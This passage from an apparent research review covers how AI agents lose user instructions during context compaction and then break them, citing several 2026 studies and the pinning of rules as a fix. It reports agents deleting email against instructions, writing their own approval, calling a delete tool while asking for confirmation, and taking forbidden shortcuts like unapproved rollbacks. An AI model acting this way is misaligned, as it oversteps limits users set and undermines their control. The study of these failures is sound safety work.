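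The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction, although the prompt has a section for the user's constraints. The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 continuations from those five summaries and in 28 of the 75 from the others. One summary also changed the task to deleting promotional email and spam, similar to the invented plans that Min and Chen found.

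When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote an approval for itself. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

The absence of email deletions before compaction is a weak baseline because it comes from an earlier stage of the work. No run continued past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so nobody knows how often the agent would have deleted email at that later stage without compaction.

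### How many instructions survive a summary

The researchers then tested 15 instructions, such as never sending email on the user's behalf, by inserting one at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. On average, 17% survived compaction. With histories of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history and the summary prompt. Instructions survived more often in shorter histories and when they came near the end of the history.

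Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found better survival in 44 real coding sessions. The users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. Stronger models may explain part of the difference, as may the closer connection between these instructions and the work. The losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
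|---|---|
| Which features to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An instruction like "don't touch the billing module" usually leaves no trace in the code, though a feature request can. The study didn't measure whether the agents later broke the instructions they had lost.

The loss grows with repeated compaction. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, although both were prompted to include constraints that should persist.

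Some agents in the same experiment cheated, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so these omissions did not start it. The cheating may even have caused the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured rule-breaking directly. Seven models each received a rule, did some unrelated work, and were then asked to do something the rule prohibited. In one task, the rule was never to email anyone outside the company, and the request was to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the model's final tool call. Each rate in the table comes from 189 runs.

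| What the agent received | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of that history | 30% |
| The summary, with the rule pinned | 0% |

Pinning means that the harness stores the rule outside the summary and inserts it word for word after every compaction.

The first row helps to explain the third. An agent that has lost a rule often does what it would have done without one, and emailing a lawyer is normal. After compaction, violations of arbitrary company rules rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of rules against things like deleting a production database rose by only 6 percentage points, because models often refuse such requests anyway.

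The summarizing model mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing rules from an agent's context. The agents did office and technical work in a simulated environment where a forbidden shortcut became available partway through. For example, an agent restoring a broken service could undo the latest release without waiting for its owner's approval. Across four such tasks, agents took the shortcut in 87% of runs when they had a summary that omitted the rules, but never when they had the full history or a summary that included the rules.

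That figure shows what can happen after a rule is lost, but it doesn't measure how often rules are lost. The researchers had also picked four tasks with high violation rates; across all ten tasks in the larger set, the rate without the rules was 62%. Compaction itself did no harm in the four-task comparison, but keeping a rule in the context didn't always prevent violations. In a separate set of six tasks, agents took the shortcut in 55% of runs without the rules and 9.3% of runs with them.

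### Keeping instructions outside the summary

Pinning a rule adds little to the context, since Chen's rules averaged about 47 tokens. Pinning also didn't make the agents refuse legitimate requests. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

The harness must first identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instructions to a separate list, which the harness placed after the summary. The list captured 90–95% of the inserted instructions. Asking the summarizing model more explicitly to preserve them worked less well. In stitched-together chat histories, ordinary summaries lost nearly all the instructions, and the more explicit request raised the share preserved to 25% with one model and 38% with another.

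Some coding agents already do something similar. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI reinserts the initial context around a compaction, and Google's Gemini CLI checks its own summary.

A pinned instruction can also become outdated. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested 35 cases in which a user had changed or withdrawn a rule. With only the conversation, models followed the old rule once. They followed it 26 times when the harness added a reminder that still contained it, and never when the reminder was updated. If the clinic's manager later lets the agent delete canceled bookings without asking, the harness must therefore change the pinned instruction too. Wang and colleagues' procedure adds new instructions to its list but has no step for removing old ones.

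### Breaking a rule that is still in view

Models also break rules that are still in their context, just as judge models give up verdicts under pressure even when they have the whole conversation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models read a file of eight formatting rules and then investigate a simulated server fault. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

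Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results broke prohibitions more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B rarely broke either. Across the study, violations were more common in longer contexts, and the number of turns made little difference once the analysis accounted for context length.

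These rules stand in for more serious ones, such as never revealing a password. They may be a poor substitute, because long incident reports lend themselves to bullet points. Gamage recommends repeating the rules before a model's "safe turn depth", the turn at which it obeys a given prohibition only half the time. For Mistral and the rule against bullet points, that was about turn 11. A useful reminder would have to come earlier, because the model is already breaking the rule often by then.

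A model that breaks a rule may still be able to recite it. Zhu and Yuan gave seven models one standing rule per conversation and tested them after 3 to 12 turns. When a reply broke the rule, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model in the copy to list its current instructions. The model restated the rule in 70 of the 79 failures. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of those failures, but the other models also restated the rule in 27 of their 32.

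One problem with this result is that a reply also counted as a failure if it obeyed the rule but answered the user's question badly. In a smaller check that scored the two separately, 17 of the 30 failed replies had obeyed the rule. The other 13 broke it, and the model restated the rule in only 3 of those cases. In some of the remaining 10, the model may have been able to restate it but declined, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in one published example.

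Longer conversations provide better evidence. The researchers tested the six models other than Gemini after 50 turns and used a program to check whether they followed the rules. The models broke the rule in 7 of 72 cases and could restate it in all seven. But in five of the seven, the rule required the model to count something in its own reply, such as words. A model can try to follow such a rule and miscount, so these five cases are weak evidence about its commitment.

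### How long agents keep waiting

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, shows when commitments fail during a conversation, which a single test at the end can't. The hazard at each step is the number of runs that fail there divided by the number that had lasted until then. If 6 of 100 runs fail at the first step and 5 of the remaining 94 fail at the second, the hazard is 6% and then 5.3%, and 89% of the runs survive both steps.

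*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one at the end. The researchers ran eight models, most of them now old, 84,540 times in total. They varied the agent's persona, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

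About 6% of agents took the small reward at the start, and roughly 82% waited until the end. Early on, 43% of the explanations for giving up were mainly about desire or temptation. In the last six steps, this fell to 16%, and 42% were mainly about weighing pros and cons. The agents were allowed to take the small reward, so those that did hadn't necessarily broken an instruction or a promise.

The study also links more deliberation to more contradiction. The researchers counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words in the final reasoning of agents that had taken the reward. They recorded a contradiction when the same text supported both waiting and taking the reward.

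| Frequency of reasoning words | Texts with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.43% |
| Second quarter | 1.54% |
| Third quarter | 1.15% |
| Highest quarter | 1.89% |

This is weak evidence that thinking longer makes a model inconsistent. The analysis measures the density of certain words rather than the length of the reasoning, and the correlation is only 0.04, where 1 is perfect. It also leaves out every agent that kept waiting. The two measures overlap, since a sentence like "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" contains both a reasoning word and a contradiction.

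### Why a pruning study needs the full history

To measure the effect of pruning, a researcher has to compare the pruned and full histories at the same point in the task. In Gamage's experiment, Mistral's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell by 40 points between its reports at turns 5 and 16, without any compaction. If a researcher had compacted the history at turn 10 and compared only those two reports, compaction might have seemed to cause the drop.

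Wang and colleagues made this comparison with gpt-oss-120b. After a long history of tool use, the agent received a request that tested one of six instructions, and a judge model decided whether its response complied. The percentages exclude responses the judge couldn't classify.

| What the agent received | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full history with the instruction near the start | 73.4% |
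| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the instruction repeated after it | 99.7% |

The agent followed the instruction only 73.4% of the time with its full history, and compaction lowered that rate by about 42 points. The 68-point gap between the last two rows also includes the 26-point difference between an instruction near the start of a long history and one repeated just before the request.

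With other models, the error can reverse the conclusion. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen3-30B-A3B followed the instruction 45.7% of the time with the full history, about as often as when it had never received the instruction. After the history containing the instruction was compacted, the rate rose by 14 points to 59.8%. Compaction appears to lower the rate by 40 points if the 59.8% is compared instead with the 99.9% measured when the instruction came after the summary. Some of the 14-point gain may come from the shorter text alone, because the researchers didn't test a summary of a history that never contained the instruction.

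In Chen's experiment, by contrast, no model broke a rule with the full history, so compaction accounts for all the violations that followed. Those histories were much shorter, at around 6,000 tokens in the one length check the paper reports. The lack of violations at that length doesn't show that there would be none at 100,000 tokens, where the same model might ignore a rule it can still read.
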